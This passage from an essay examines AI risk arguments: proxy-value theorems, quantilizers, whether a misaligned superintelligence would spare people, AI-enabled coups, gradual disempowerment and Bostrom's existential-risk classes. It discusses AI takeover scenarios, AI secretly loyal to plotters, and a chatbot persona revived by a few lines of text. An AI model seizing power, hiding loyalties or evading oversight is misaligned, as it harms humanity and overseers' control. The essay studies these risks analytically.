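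2. Training gives the agent its own value function, *g*, on the same scale. The researchers can't make *g* identical to *f*, but they can guarantee that the two disagree on at most a share *β* of the states. This guarantee is the proxy condition: Pr[*g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] ≤ *β*, where *x* is a state picked at random and every state is equally likely.
3. The agent then acts on the world. At first every state has some probability, and the agent moves probability towards states that *g* rates highly. The number *k* measures its optimising power. At *k* = 0 nothing changes, and as *k* grows without limit all the probability ends up where *g* is at or near its highest value.
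4. A value function *g* is catastrophic if expected human value falls to the lowest level of *f* as *k* grows without limit. This must happen whatever the starting probabilities and whatever method the agent uses to optimise.

"Catastrophic" here means the worst state in *X*, even if that state is as minor as a late train.

Theorem 4.1 covers the case where people don't rate any state as perfect and don't rate all states the same. A catastrophic *g* that meets the proxy condition then exists if and only if *β* ≥ 1/|*X*|, where |*X*| is the number of states. Since a single state makes up 1/|*X*| of the total, the condition rules out catastrophe only if it allows no disagreement at all. The proof that one error is enough uses an agent that rates the state people like least as 1 and rates every other state as people do.

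Theorem 4.2 allows for perfect states. If *f* takes at least three different values and people rate *m* states as perfect, a catastrophic *g* exists if and only if *β* ≥ (*m* + 1)/|*X*|. For its values to be catastrophic, the agent has to undervalue all the perfect states as well as overvalue the worst one. With 100 states, nine of them perfect, keeping disagreement below 10% rules out catastrophe. This guarantee is limited, because an agent might rate the worst state exactly as highly as the perfect ones. It could then end up in either, depending on how it optimises, but the strict definition doesn't count its values as catastrophic.

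### The railway junction

Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People rate the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. The agent agrees about the first three but rates the crash 1.0. It is wrong about one state in four, so *β* must be at least 1/4 for the agent to pass the test.

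Calculating what happens at different levels of power requires choosing a method of optimisation. The paper's main example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which makes the probability of each state proportional to *p*(*x*)e^(*kg*(*x*)), where *p*(*x*) is the state's starting probability. If all four states start equally likely, an agent with *k* = 10 gives the crash a weight of e^10 (about 22,000) and the best state a weight of e^9 (about 8,100). The crash then has a probability of about 70%.

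The table shows the expected human value for this agent and two others. One shares people's values exactly. The other also makes a single error, rating the 0.7 outcome at 0.95, but it rates the crash correctly.

| Optimising power, *k* | No error | Rates the crash 1.0 | Rates the 0.7 outcome 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
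| 50 | 0.90 | 0.006 | 0.72 |
| Without limit | 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 |

Both mistaken agents are wrong about one state in four, but one causes a crash and the other delays a train. People do better with the second agent than with no agent at all, however powerful it is. How often an agent is wrong is therefore a poor guide to how badly things will turn out. The outcome depends on whether people can live with the state the agent most prefers among those it could bring about.

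The table also shows how the effect of an error can grow with an agent's power, which Worley's argument for caution depends on but Worley didn't explain. At *k* = 1, the agent that likes crashes does only 0.12 worse than the agent with no error. At *k* = 50, the gap is almost as wide as it can be. Good results from a weak system are therefore poor evidence that a strong one with the same values will do well. But a sharp split between success and disaster appears only as power becomes very large, and even then the result for one of the two mistaken agents is in between.

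### Two harder tests

To see whether ignoring trivial disagreements helps, Cross and colleagues consider a world that varies continuously, like the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. They require that *g* and *f* differ by more than some tolerance *α* with probability less than *β*. Theorem 5.1 shows that catastrophic value functions exist however small *α* and *β* are. The proof adds a spike to *g* at the point that people like least. The spike is so thin that random testing will almost certainly miss it, but a powerful enough agent will find it.

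A stronger guarantee does work, namely that *g* is never off by more than *ε* in any state. The agent can then overrate its favourite state and underrate the best state by at most *ε* each, so choosing its favourite leaves people at most 2*ε* worse off than the best state would. If every rating is within 0.05 of the truth, for example, people lose at most 0.1. Small errors therefore do little harm even when the maximiser has unlimited power, provided that they're small everywhere. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal summary of the research, Cross and colleagues acknowledge that a condition of this kind rules out the worst value functions. They doubt that anybody could guarantee it, since a change in a tiny part of the possible states can break it.

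In another version of the model, the agent cares about every attribute that people care about and always prefers more of each, but may trade them off differently. Neth had suggested studying proxies like this. For example, an AI system that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant may care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It might still spend the whole budget on the cheapest food available and serve an enormous number of terrible meals.

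Theorem 6.1 limits how bad this can get. Call a state efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. An agent of this kind can push human value down to a level *η* if and only if people rate some efficient state at *η* or lower. So it might pick the efficient state that people like least, but it won't needlessly sacrifice things they value. It could reach the worst state of all only if the set of possibilities made that state efficient, which Cross and colleagues call possible but "not terribly natural". An agent that understood all of people's values and got only their relative importance wrong could still do great damage, but much less than one that missed a value such as boredom entirely.

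### How likely is a fatal error?

All these theorems concern whether catastrophic value functions exist, not how often training would produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the spike in their proof unnatural and saying they expect the most natural value functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

In the railway example, suppose the agent misrates one of the four outcomes, each is equally likely to be the one it misrates, and the mistaken rating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Unlimited optimisation then causes a crash only if the agent misrates the crash and rates it above 0.9, which happens 2.5% of the time. Both trains still go straight 75% of the time.

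With many more states, though, the odds reverse. Suppose there are a million states, almost all of them worthless, with the best worth 0.9, and an agent misjudges one in a thousand at random. About 100 of its roughly 1,000 errors will be ratings above 0.9. The agent's favourite state is then almost certainly a mistake and almost certainly worthless, even though its values are right for 99.9% of states. Defenders of the catastrophe claim can say that this case is the more realistic one, since most ways of arranging matter contain no people.

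But trained systems don't make errors at random. A system that learns general patterns will tend to misjudge similar states in similar ways, and it may be reliably right about obvious disasters such as a train crash. Calculating the probability of catastrophe requires knowing how likely training is to produce each possible *g*. Cross and colleagues consider assuming that simpler functions are more likely, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. They report that the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small.

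Some dangerous errors seem natural. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can pass through a useful intermediate state on the way to its real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being in the intermediate state, the agent may stay there and never go for the goal. For example, if the goal gives a reward of 100 once every 1,000 steps, it averages 0.1 per step, so an agent that gets 5 per step in the intermediate state does far better by staying. A person who hoards money and never spends it makes the same mistake. People often reward progress towards a goal because it's easier to see than the goal itself, so this kind of error deserves more worry than an invisible spike.

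### Agents that don't push to the limit

The theorems also assume an agent that keeps pushing towards whatever it rates highest. Grace doubts that useful AI systems must work this way. She describes a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, to one that also opens the windows cleverly, to one that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. A system that makes business plans for a supermarket chain could behave much as a good manager does, without looking for strange ways to take over the world for the chain. If extreme maximisers tend to have terrible side effects, customers have some reason not to buy them. Competition may still favour systems that pursue goals more effectively, and Grace doesn't claim to know which pressure is stronger.

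Engineers might also limit optimisation on purpose. Cross and colleagues recommend research into quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top-scoring share, *q*, of the available actions instead of always taking the one with the highest score.

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a plan to raise profits, and the system scores 1,000 plans of the sort human managers come up with. One plan would be a disaster but gets the highest score because it exploits a flaw in the scoring. A maximiser always picks that plan. A quantilizer with *q* at 10% picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so it has a 1% chance of choosing the disaster.

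This works because the system is never more than 1/*q* times as likely to choose a given plan as a random pick from the whole list would be. Its expected harm therefore can't exceed 1/*q* times that of a random pick. With *q* at 10%, the expected harm is at most ten times that of a manager's plan chosen at random, no matter how badly the scoring fails.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the list. If ordinary managers' plans are already risky, ten times that risk may be intolerable. A 1% chance of disaster per choice also adds up over many choices. Making *q* smaller yields better plans but makes the system more like a maximiser. A quantilizer in one company also does not restrain a maximiser in another. The quantilizer is therefore an incomplete remedy, but it shows that a system with flawed goals need not push them to a disastrous extreme.

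### Would a misaligned superintelligence spare people?

The argument that a superintelligence would kill everyone can rest on Bostrom's point that most goals give an agent reason to acquire resources and protect itself. People use land and energy, and they might switch the AI off or build a rival to it. An AI that didn't care about people would therefore gain by removing them and lose nothing, even if it didn't hate them.

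Christiano has argued in online exchanges with Soares that a misaligned AI could easily have a very slight concern for people, and that this might be enough to keep them alive. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI in command of the solar system could leave Earth its sunlight and still have practically everything.

Soares answers that slight concern has to be concern for the right thing. An AI with a faint interest in something like people might satisfy that interest better with other things than with actual people living as they wish. People were fond enough of wolves to keep them around, but they bred some of the wolves' descendants into pugs. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that a world of flourishing people isn't the most efficient way to serve "strange alien purposes".

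This answer gives more reason to doubt that people would flourish than that they would survive. An AI might need to get a great many details right to create the best possible future, but it needs far fewer to avoid killing people. People would still survive under many slightly wrong versions of "leave them alone", though it's harder to be confident that they would be happy with how they were living.

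People might also survive because they are useful. Ethiopian wolves could easily eat the young of gelada monkeys, yet the monkeys let them wander among the young. Zoologists suspect the wolves leave the young alone because they catch more rodents near the monkeys. People could wipe out honeybees but need them to pollinate crops. An AI might similarly need people to run its power stations and factories, at least until it had robots to replace them.

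That last condition is the weak point. If a person's work is worth 1 unit a day, and machines could produce 2 units a day on the land that feeds that person, an AI that cared only about output would want the land. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them. Trade protects people somewhat early on, but much less once machines can do everything.

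A related argument is that fighting uses up resources, so powerful groups often avoid one another or divide up what they both want. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to kill people, but also to find resources elsewhere. Grace makes a similar point about human society, where most people with bad intentions behave tolerably because they wouldn't gain from crime. But she expects incentives to work less well on more capable creatures. An AI's indifference to people wouldn't protect them much either, just as loggers harm rainforest animals without bearing them a grudge.

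More recent work treats the death toll as a separate question. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes deaths during a takeover from deaths caused by the industrial expansion that follows. He thinks a takeover could well kill a large part of humanity without killing everyone. An AI that could barely win might need to kill people quickly, while a far stronger one might disarm them with little violence. Afterwards, factories could make the planet too hot or toxic for anyone to live on, unless the AI made the small effort needed to prevent that. Extinction would then depend on how the AI won and whether it cared enough to make that effort, and nobody can yet estimate either with much confidence.

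Suppose an AI leaves eight billion people with food, medicine and peace, but never again lets them decide anything important or travel beyond the Moon. By Bostrom's definition this is still an existential catastrophe, because humanity has permanently lost most of its potential. Someone who argues that misaligned AI must mean catastrophe can therefore drop the claim that everyone dies. But "catastrophe" then covers both a comfortable life under permanent guardianship and the death of everyone on Earth. People who care chiefly about the very long future may accept that. Almost everyone else would see an enormous difference between the two, and would want to know which policies make the milder outcome more likely.

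### Could a future without people be good?

Unaligned AIs might have lives worth living. If so, a future that belonged to them could be very valuable even if it contained no people. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano asks which AIs would be good successors, meaning AIs that humanity could reasonably hand the world over to. He argues that an AI can be a good successor without being aligned with human wishes.

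Yudkowsky is open to strange successors. In *Value is Fragile*, he says that a galaxy full of beings he couldn't understand, pursuing pleasures he couldn't imagine, is what the future looks like "if things go right". But he argues that such beings won't appear by themselves. Evolution happened to give people a form of boredom that seeks novelty for its own sake. He expects most maximisers to explore only as much as is efficient and then repeat the best thing they have found.

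Yudkowsky's list of essentials is fairly short, though. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, while warning that any such list is a fool's errand. If an alien species had independently evolved just these few things, he writes, "we might even want to be friends". An AI with all three could still want something its developers never intended. It would be misaligned, but by Yudkowsky's standard the future it created might be worth having.

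Much therefore depends on whether training would produce those qualities. Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine could feel joy if carefully built to, but in the passages Hanson quotes, they consider this no more likely to happen by accident than an AI insisting on a "correct" number of stones in its dwellings. Today's systems learn from an immense amount of human writing, which makes them less alien than a mind assembled at random, and they might pick up some human traits from it. But a system can write movingly about joy without feeling any, and there is no agreed test for whether a system feels joy.

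Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares regard changes of value among humanity's other descendants as minor. Yet people's values have changed a great deal over the past thousand years and will presumably change again. If any small change destroyed all value, ordinary history would have destroyed it long ago. The best reply is that people still get bored, feel sympathy and have experiences however much their culture changes, while an AI might do none of these. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that value is fragile only in certain respects, and that a misaligned AI might go wrong in others.

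Even if an AI successor would be valuable, perhaps people should not accept it. Christiano distinguishes whether an AI is a good successor from whether it deserves moral consideration. A conscious AI might have a strong claim not to suffer without having any claim to the whole world. Handing over control would also be very hard to undo if people turned out to be wrong about what the AI felt. And if the AI had killed eight billion people to take control, that would still be a catastrophe for them, however happy the AI was afterwards.

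## Why aligned AI could still lead to a bad future

Suppose engineers learn to build AI systems that always do what their owners want, and never lie to them, resist orders to shut down, or take anything for themselves. According to the good-future claim, the last of the four in the binary framing, a superintelligence like this would bring a very good future. But it could also help a few people rule everyone else. Even if nobody used it that way, people might lose their influence over the world because institutions no longer needed them, or because competition pushed everyone into choices they regretted.

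### Power without other people's cooperation

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. Those people can refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the communities they come from may lose their support. If AI systems could fight, spy, make arrests and collect taxes, a ruler could govern without anyone's consent.

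Suppose a president who has lost an election needs 20 commanders to keep him in office, and each is 90% likely to go along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 will go along is only about 12%. If he has replaced 15 of them with AI systems that always obey him, the chance rises to about 59%. Real commanders watch one another before choosing sides, so their decisions aren't independent, but a plotter still gains from having fewer people to win over.

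In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that others later use, including military robots. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to an AI far better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

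A coup like this can succeed only if AI can do the work it requires, a small group controls that AI, and nobody else has AI strong enough to stop them. If alignment means obedience to an owner, it makes control by a small group easier, because a plotter would hesitate to put an army under the control of AI that might pursue its own goals. A plotter who used unreliable AI anyway would create a further danger, because he would have to trust it with weapons and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check.

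The best objection to fears of an AI-assisted coup is that the plotters' opponents would have AI too. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments could all use obedient systems to resist, and developers could train AI to refuse to help anyone take power illegally. These safeguards might well work. But people would still have to decide how widely to share powerful AI and whether it should put the law above its owner's orders, and they could get both decisions wrong even after fully solving the technical problem of alignment. An AI secretly loyal to the plotters could also go undetected until the coup.

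### Human and AI takeovers compared

Davidson (2025) questions whether a takeover by a person would be better than a takeover by a machine, as many people would assume. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note shared for feedback, he argues that today's AI systems are kinder, more patient and more honest than people. He attributes this to training, because developers reward AI systems for behaving well, whereas evolution and ordinary life often reward people for being selfish.

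The fair comparison, though, is between the people and the AI systems that would seize power. Both are likely to be worse than average for their group, which could reverse the ranking. Suppose people's values range evenly from 30 to 70 on some moral scale, while AI systems' values are harder to predict and range evenly from 0 to 120. Suppose also that any person or AI system below 40 would seize power if they could. AI systems then average 60 and people 50, but among those who would seize power, AI systems average 20 and people 35.

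Davidson thinks this view is too hard on AI. Whether an AI seizes power probably depends less on how good its long-term goals are than on whether it respects the law and other people's freedom. Developers might give an AI good goals but fail to teach it restraint. A person who seizes power, by contrast, is likely to be unusually self-obsessed and callous, and may act out of revenge or sadism. Davidson allows that a dictator who already has everything might treat people better than one still fighting for power.

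*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but it also gives a good reason for doubt. Future systems may be trained mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, and an AI trained that way might waste much of the future on things people find worthless. In the comments on the online forum LessWrong, one reader recalled that he and others had considered the question before and concluded that a human takeover was probably better.

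Neither side has much evidence about systems that don't exist yet. But the claim that aligned AI would lead to a good future is doubtful whichever side is right, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey a dictator whose orders ruined the future.

### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose control of the future without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, and their argument starts from why institutions serve people as well as they do. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have even more influence because institutions depend on them. This influence is easy to overlook because people have always had it. A shop sells you coffee because you have money, and you have money because somebody needs your work. In the United States, consumer spending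 makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national output for more than a century.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do others. AI might eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, and a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. People might therefore be doing well shortly before things went badly wrong.

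Governments depend on people for taxes as well as for soldiers. States funded mainly by oil can often ignore their citizens, and a state funded mainly by AI companies might do the same. A general strike threatens most of a government's income if workers pay 80% of its taxes, but it might put little pressure on ministers if workers pay only 5%.

Culture also depends on people to keep it alive. An ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them, which limits how much harm it can do. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going without any human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile, hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, where they became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of text are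 now enough to make another company's model behave like it. This has done little harm, but it shows how machines could help preserve a piece of culture.

Gradual disempowerment could be mild or severe. In the mild version, people are richer than today but decide very little. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford to live. Neither version requires an AI system to disobey anyone. For example, the AI that runs a farm and the AI that buys the farm to build a data centre could both be following their owners' instructions exactly.

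### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another only moves the problem. If companies stopped paying wages, for example, the government could tax them and give everyone an income. The income would keep people fed, but the government would then support its citizens instead of being supported by them, which would shift power from citizens to the government. If citizens asked the government to protect them from AI-generated propaganda, it would also gain power over what they read. Giving voters more direct power instead would give more influence over the state to anyone who could sway public opinion with AI.

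Problems in one institution could also worsen problems in the others. Suppose a haulage company replaces its drivers with AI and doubles its profits. It spends some of the money on lobbying for looser rules and on advertisements that make human drivers look reckless. The new rules let it automate further, which brings in more money for lobbying. The former drivers now pay less tax, so ministers have less reason to listen to them. The tobacco industry similarly used its wealth for decades to influence policy and public attitudes.

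People might keep some power by owning assets. If everyone held shares in AI companies, they would have an income without working. Suppose those companies reinvest all their profits, while a family spends 10% of its investment income and reinvests the rest at the same rate of return. By the time the companies have grown 1,000-fold, the family's wealth has grown about 500-fold, so its share of the economy has halved even though it is much richer.

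This is a good reply to the severe version as long as the law protects the family's property. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. That example supports the mild version better than the severe one, since the aristocrats mostly remained comfortable. Gradual disempowerment would threaten people's survival only if they lost their property as well as their jobs, perhaps because governments no longer needed their support and stopped protecting it.

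In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes the broader objection that accounts of gradual decline contain only feedback that makes things worse, and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that in reality people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight back. He borrows the historian Roland's image of a technology as an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through.

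Jedlička is right that these accounts contain little about conflict, but he overstates his case against Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether people would notice the danger and try to stop it, and give reasons why such attempts could backfire. Resistance also works best early, while a strike can still hurt an employer, but if wages rise at first, people may not yet see anything to resist. Jedlička expects progress to branch, reverse or jump, and suggests that fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the AI arrives. He does not claim that opposition would lead to a good outcome.

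### Results that nobody chose

Competition could lead loyal AI systems to a result that all their owners dislike. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction although no single person or machine causes it. In one of them, companies in fields such as construction and utilities automate fully and trade mostly with one another. They form a "production web" that eventually needs nothing from anyone outside it, and it uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

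Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process, such as a war or an economy, that continues in much the same way no matter who performs each part. If a cautious company left the production web, a less cautious one could take over its customers, and the web would keep growing.

A simple case shows the pressure on each company. Two companies each have an AI chief executive that meets its board every week to make sure it is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow both companies down. In the table, higher numbers mean a better result for the first company's board.

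| | Rival keeps the meetings | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **First company keeps the meetings** | 3 | 1 |
| **First company drops them** | 4 | 2 |

Each company is better off without the meetings, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop them and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept them. An AI executive could explain this honestly, warn its board that it will serve them less well without the meetings, and still be ordered to drop them.

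When Critch published his stories, other alignment researchers objected that the AI executives in them weren't aligned. They argued that an aligned executive could build factories as fast as its rivals and still hand over the proceeds when shareholders wanted them, and shareholders would presumably want to use some of that money to stay alive. Keeping people alive would cost a huge economy very little, so a company that paid for it would fall behind only slowly. A few powerful governments could also ban the most dangerous practices, since their AI advisers would warn them that they were about to die along with everyone else.

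If AI systems are loyal and competent, it is hard to believe that the production web would kill everyone, but smaller disasters are more plausible. Governments have so far avoided nuclear war, where the danger is sudden and obvious, but they have done much worse at limiting climate change, where each country adds a little to a harm that comes later. AI systems might also be loyal but bad at bargaining. Two governments could let their military AI systems threaten instant retaliation because everyone involved sincerely believed this would keep the peace, and then end up in a war too fast for anyone to stop.

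### Smaller harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is a sudden, enormous event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and governments of every kind watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to handle. For example, a long blackout does more damage when people are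 out of work and don't believe official instructions.

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) treat existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is an outside danger, such as a new virus. Vulnerability is the weakness that makes a society likely to succumb to it, and exposure is how far the two come into contact. If AI halved a hazard but raised both vulnerability and exposure by 50%, the risk would rise by about 12%. AI surveillance, one of their examples, could help governments catch somebody engineering a pandemic. But it could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, or make nuclear war more likely by revealing weapons that each side thought were safe from attack.

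Making each AI system more obedient wouldn't solve problems like these. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. It concludes that much of the work on this risk would have to come later, through managing how AI enters society and making sure people can meet their basic needs.

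The weakest step in Kasirzadeh's argument is the one from serious damage to permanent collapse. Societies have often rebuilt after wars and epidemics. Jedlička's objection applies here too, because an alarmed public might demand repairs before the final shock came. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account their resistance leads to more surveillance. Her scenario is a thought experiment, and she doesn't estimate how likely this is.

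Most of the harm in Kasirzadeh's scenario also comes from criminals, governments and reckless companies, and none of it requires a superintelligence. If an aligned superintelligence arrived in time, it might help repair the damage. The scenario is therefore a better reason to worry about the period before superintelligence than to doubt what an aligned superintelligence could do.

### Would a good adviser prevent this?

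Defenders of the good-future claim mainly respond to all these scenarios by arguing that a truly aligned superintelligence would see the disaster coming and tell its users how to avoid it. The users would listen, because they don't want to die or lose everything. If the disaster happened anyway, the AI must have misled them, or else misunderstood or ignored what they wanted. On this view, gradual disempowerment and the production web are alignment failures.

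How good this reply is depends on whom the AI serves. It fails for coups, because a general who wants to rule the country would welcome an AI's help in seizing power and has no reason to want a warning. It works better where almost everyone would lose, as in the production web. Gradual disempowerment falls somewhere in between. Those who own the most AI might grow richer and more powerful for a long time while everyone else lost influence, so an AI that served them faithfully might have nothing to warn them about.

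Users must also be willing and able to take good advice. The two boards in the table already know that they would both be better off keeping their meetings. Neither can get that result alone, so they need an agreement that each is sure the other will stick to. AI advisers could help by drafting terms and detecting cheating. A few governments or large companies might well reach a deal, but it would be much harder for thousands of small firms in countries with different laws. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more money a restriction costs, the greater the incentive to get round it.

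A warning from an aligned AI is far more useful while people still hold most of the jobs, votes and weapons than afterwards. But people can ignore its advice, just as smokers can ignore their doctors'.

The reply supports a more modest claim, that loyal, honest and highly capable AI would make many of these disasters less likely. Someone could reasonably conclude that building such AI is the best way to prevent them. But the good-future claim is that alignment is enough by itself, which is false if the outcome also depends on who owns the AI and whether its users can agree.

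### When "aligned" covers every good outcome

A defender could answer that an AI that helps a general overthrow a government was never truly aligned, because it wasn't aligned with humanity, and that the AI executives weren't aligned either if together they left everyone worse off. But this answer makes it true by definition that aligned AI brings a good future, because every bad outcome counts as proof that the AI was misaligned. The claim then means only that AI that brings a good future brings a good future, so it can't be used to predict anything.

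The new definition makes the other parts of the binary framing harder to defend. Engineers who had made an AI perfectly obedient and honest could no longer say they had aligned it, because its alignment would also depend on what its owner did next and perhaps on what other companies' AI systems were doing. "Misaligned" would cover an AI that exterminates humanity, an AI that serves a petty dictator for ten years, and an AI whose owner is stuck in a wasteful contest with a rival. The claim that misaligned AI must mean existential catastrophe would be false, because people could recover from some of these outcomes.

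Kulveit and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the word "alignment" separately to AI systems and to institutions. In both cases they mean the degree to which something gives people what they want. They can therefore say that every AI system in a country is well aligned with its user while the economy is becoming less aligned with the population. Someone who uses the word this way can still argue that aligned AI systems will lead to aligned institutions, but has to explain how.

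## Technological maturity and permanent stagnation

According to the build-or-forgo claim, a future without superintelligence is a failure. Bostrom makes the best-known argument for this judgement, counting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lives well.

### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes.

- Human extinction: "Humanity goes extinct prematurely, i.e., before reaching technological maturity."
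- Permanent stagnation: "Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity."
- Flawed realization: humanity does become technologically mature, but the result is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, but later developments permanently ruin them.

"Humanity" here means all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including any new species or machines that succeed us. Technological maturity means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". A mature civilisation could settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds. It doesn't have to do any of this, but it must be able to develop the means quickly and easily. A flaw is "dismal" if it leaves only a small part of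 the possible value, and "irremediable" if nobody can feasibly fix it later.

Permanent stagnation takes three forms.

- Unrecovered collapse: civilisation loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never gets it back.
- Plateauing: progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity.
- Recurrent collapse: civilisation falls and recovers over and over again.

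Each form of permanent stagnation needs a special explanation. Survivors of a nuclear war would probably rebuild, so an unrecovered collapse requires something that stops them, such as the loss of a vital resource. Recurrent collapse requires a cause that can destroy global civilisation without killing everyone, and that can return each time despite what people learned from the last collapse. A plateau might come from a world government that blocks new technology and uses constant surveillance to make its own overthrow impossible. Bostrom argues that the longer the period, the more likely any of these patterns is to end in technological maturity or extinction. In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), he called these outcomes "crunches" and thought them much less likely than sudden extinction.

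### Where AI fits in the scheme

If a misaligned AI killed every human and then built an advanced civilisation across the galaxy, this would be human extinction in ordinary language but probably not in Bostrom's scheme, because the AI is itself intelligent and originated on Earth. His closest example is a future where machines without consciousness replace biological minds. He classes that as flawed realization because the future would be very wealthy, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it. The result would be extinction if the AI broke down soon after killing everyone, and it might not be a catastrophe if the AI led a rich and happy life. In 2002 Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence twice, once among sudden extinctions and once among futures that achieve only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable.

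An aligned superintelligence would probably bring technological maturity quickly, but a technologically mature civilisation can still turn out badly. Bostrom describes a small group that controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals, and shapes the whole future around the group's own peculiar values. He also describes mature civilisations that start well and then decay through competition between machine intelligences. His scheme therefore does not assume that aligned AI must bring a good future.

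A permanent ban on superintelligence looks like plateauing only if humanity can't get close to the limits of technology without it. People who obeyed such a ban could still improve medicine, energy and spaceflight for a million years. They might also know how to build a superintelligence and be able to do so within a year. By Bostrom's standard they would arguably already be technologically mature, since they could quickly have the missing technology if they chose. A ban that worked by destroying the relevant knowledge and equipment would be a much clearer case of stagnation.

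### Why stagnation would be a loss

Bostrom defines stagnation in purely descriptive terms, so it isn't bad by definition. He also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. The argument that stagnation would be an enormous loss has five premises.

1. People's lives usually have positive value, and this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
2. A life of a given length and quality is worth the same whenever it takes place, and whether or not the person exists yet.
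3. Mature technology could support vastly more good lives than lesser technology. It would get more out of each unit of matter and energy, and it would reach far more of both by spreading through space.
4. A civilisation that reached maturity without a dismal flaw would have a good chance of creating those lives.
5. A civilisation that never reached maturity would not create them.

It follows that permanent stagnation loses nearly all the value the future could have held. Bostrom adopts the first two premises as simplifying assumptions, without trying to settle whether they're true. Many philosophers reject the second. If we have no moral reason to bring extra happy people into existence, then a galaxy without them is no loss.

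Bostrom gives several estimates of how many lives are at stake.

| Who lives, and where | Potential | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans on Earth | 10^16 lives | Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10^34 years of life | For every thousand stars, one planet supports a billion people for a billion years |
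| Software minds across the reachable universe | 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives | A star powers 10^42 computer operations a second, a mind needs 10^17, and stars last five billion years on average |

The estimate of ten thousand trillion lives on Earth doesn't require technological maturity. A civilisation that stopped advancing tomorrow might still reach it, so the estimate is a reason to avoid extinction but not stagnation. The case against stagnation depends on the difference between this estimate and the larger ones, which assume space settlement and software minds.

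If the largest estimate is right, a billion years of human life on Earth would amount to one part in 10^36 of what was possible. Bostrom argues that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, the expected number of lives is still 10^50. But he acknowledges that theories that add up value this way have unsolved problems with very small probabilities and with infinite amounts of value.

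### Delay and astronomical waste

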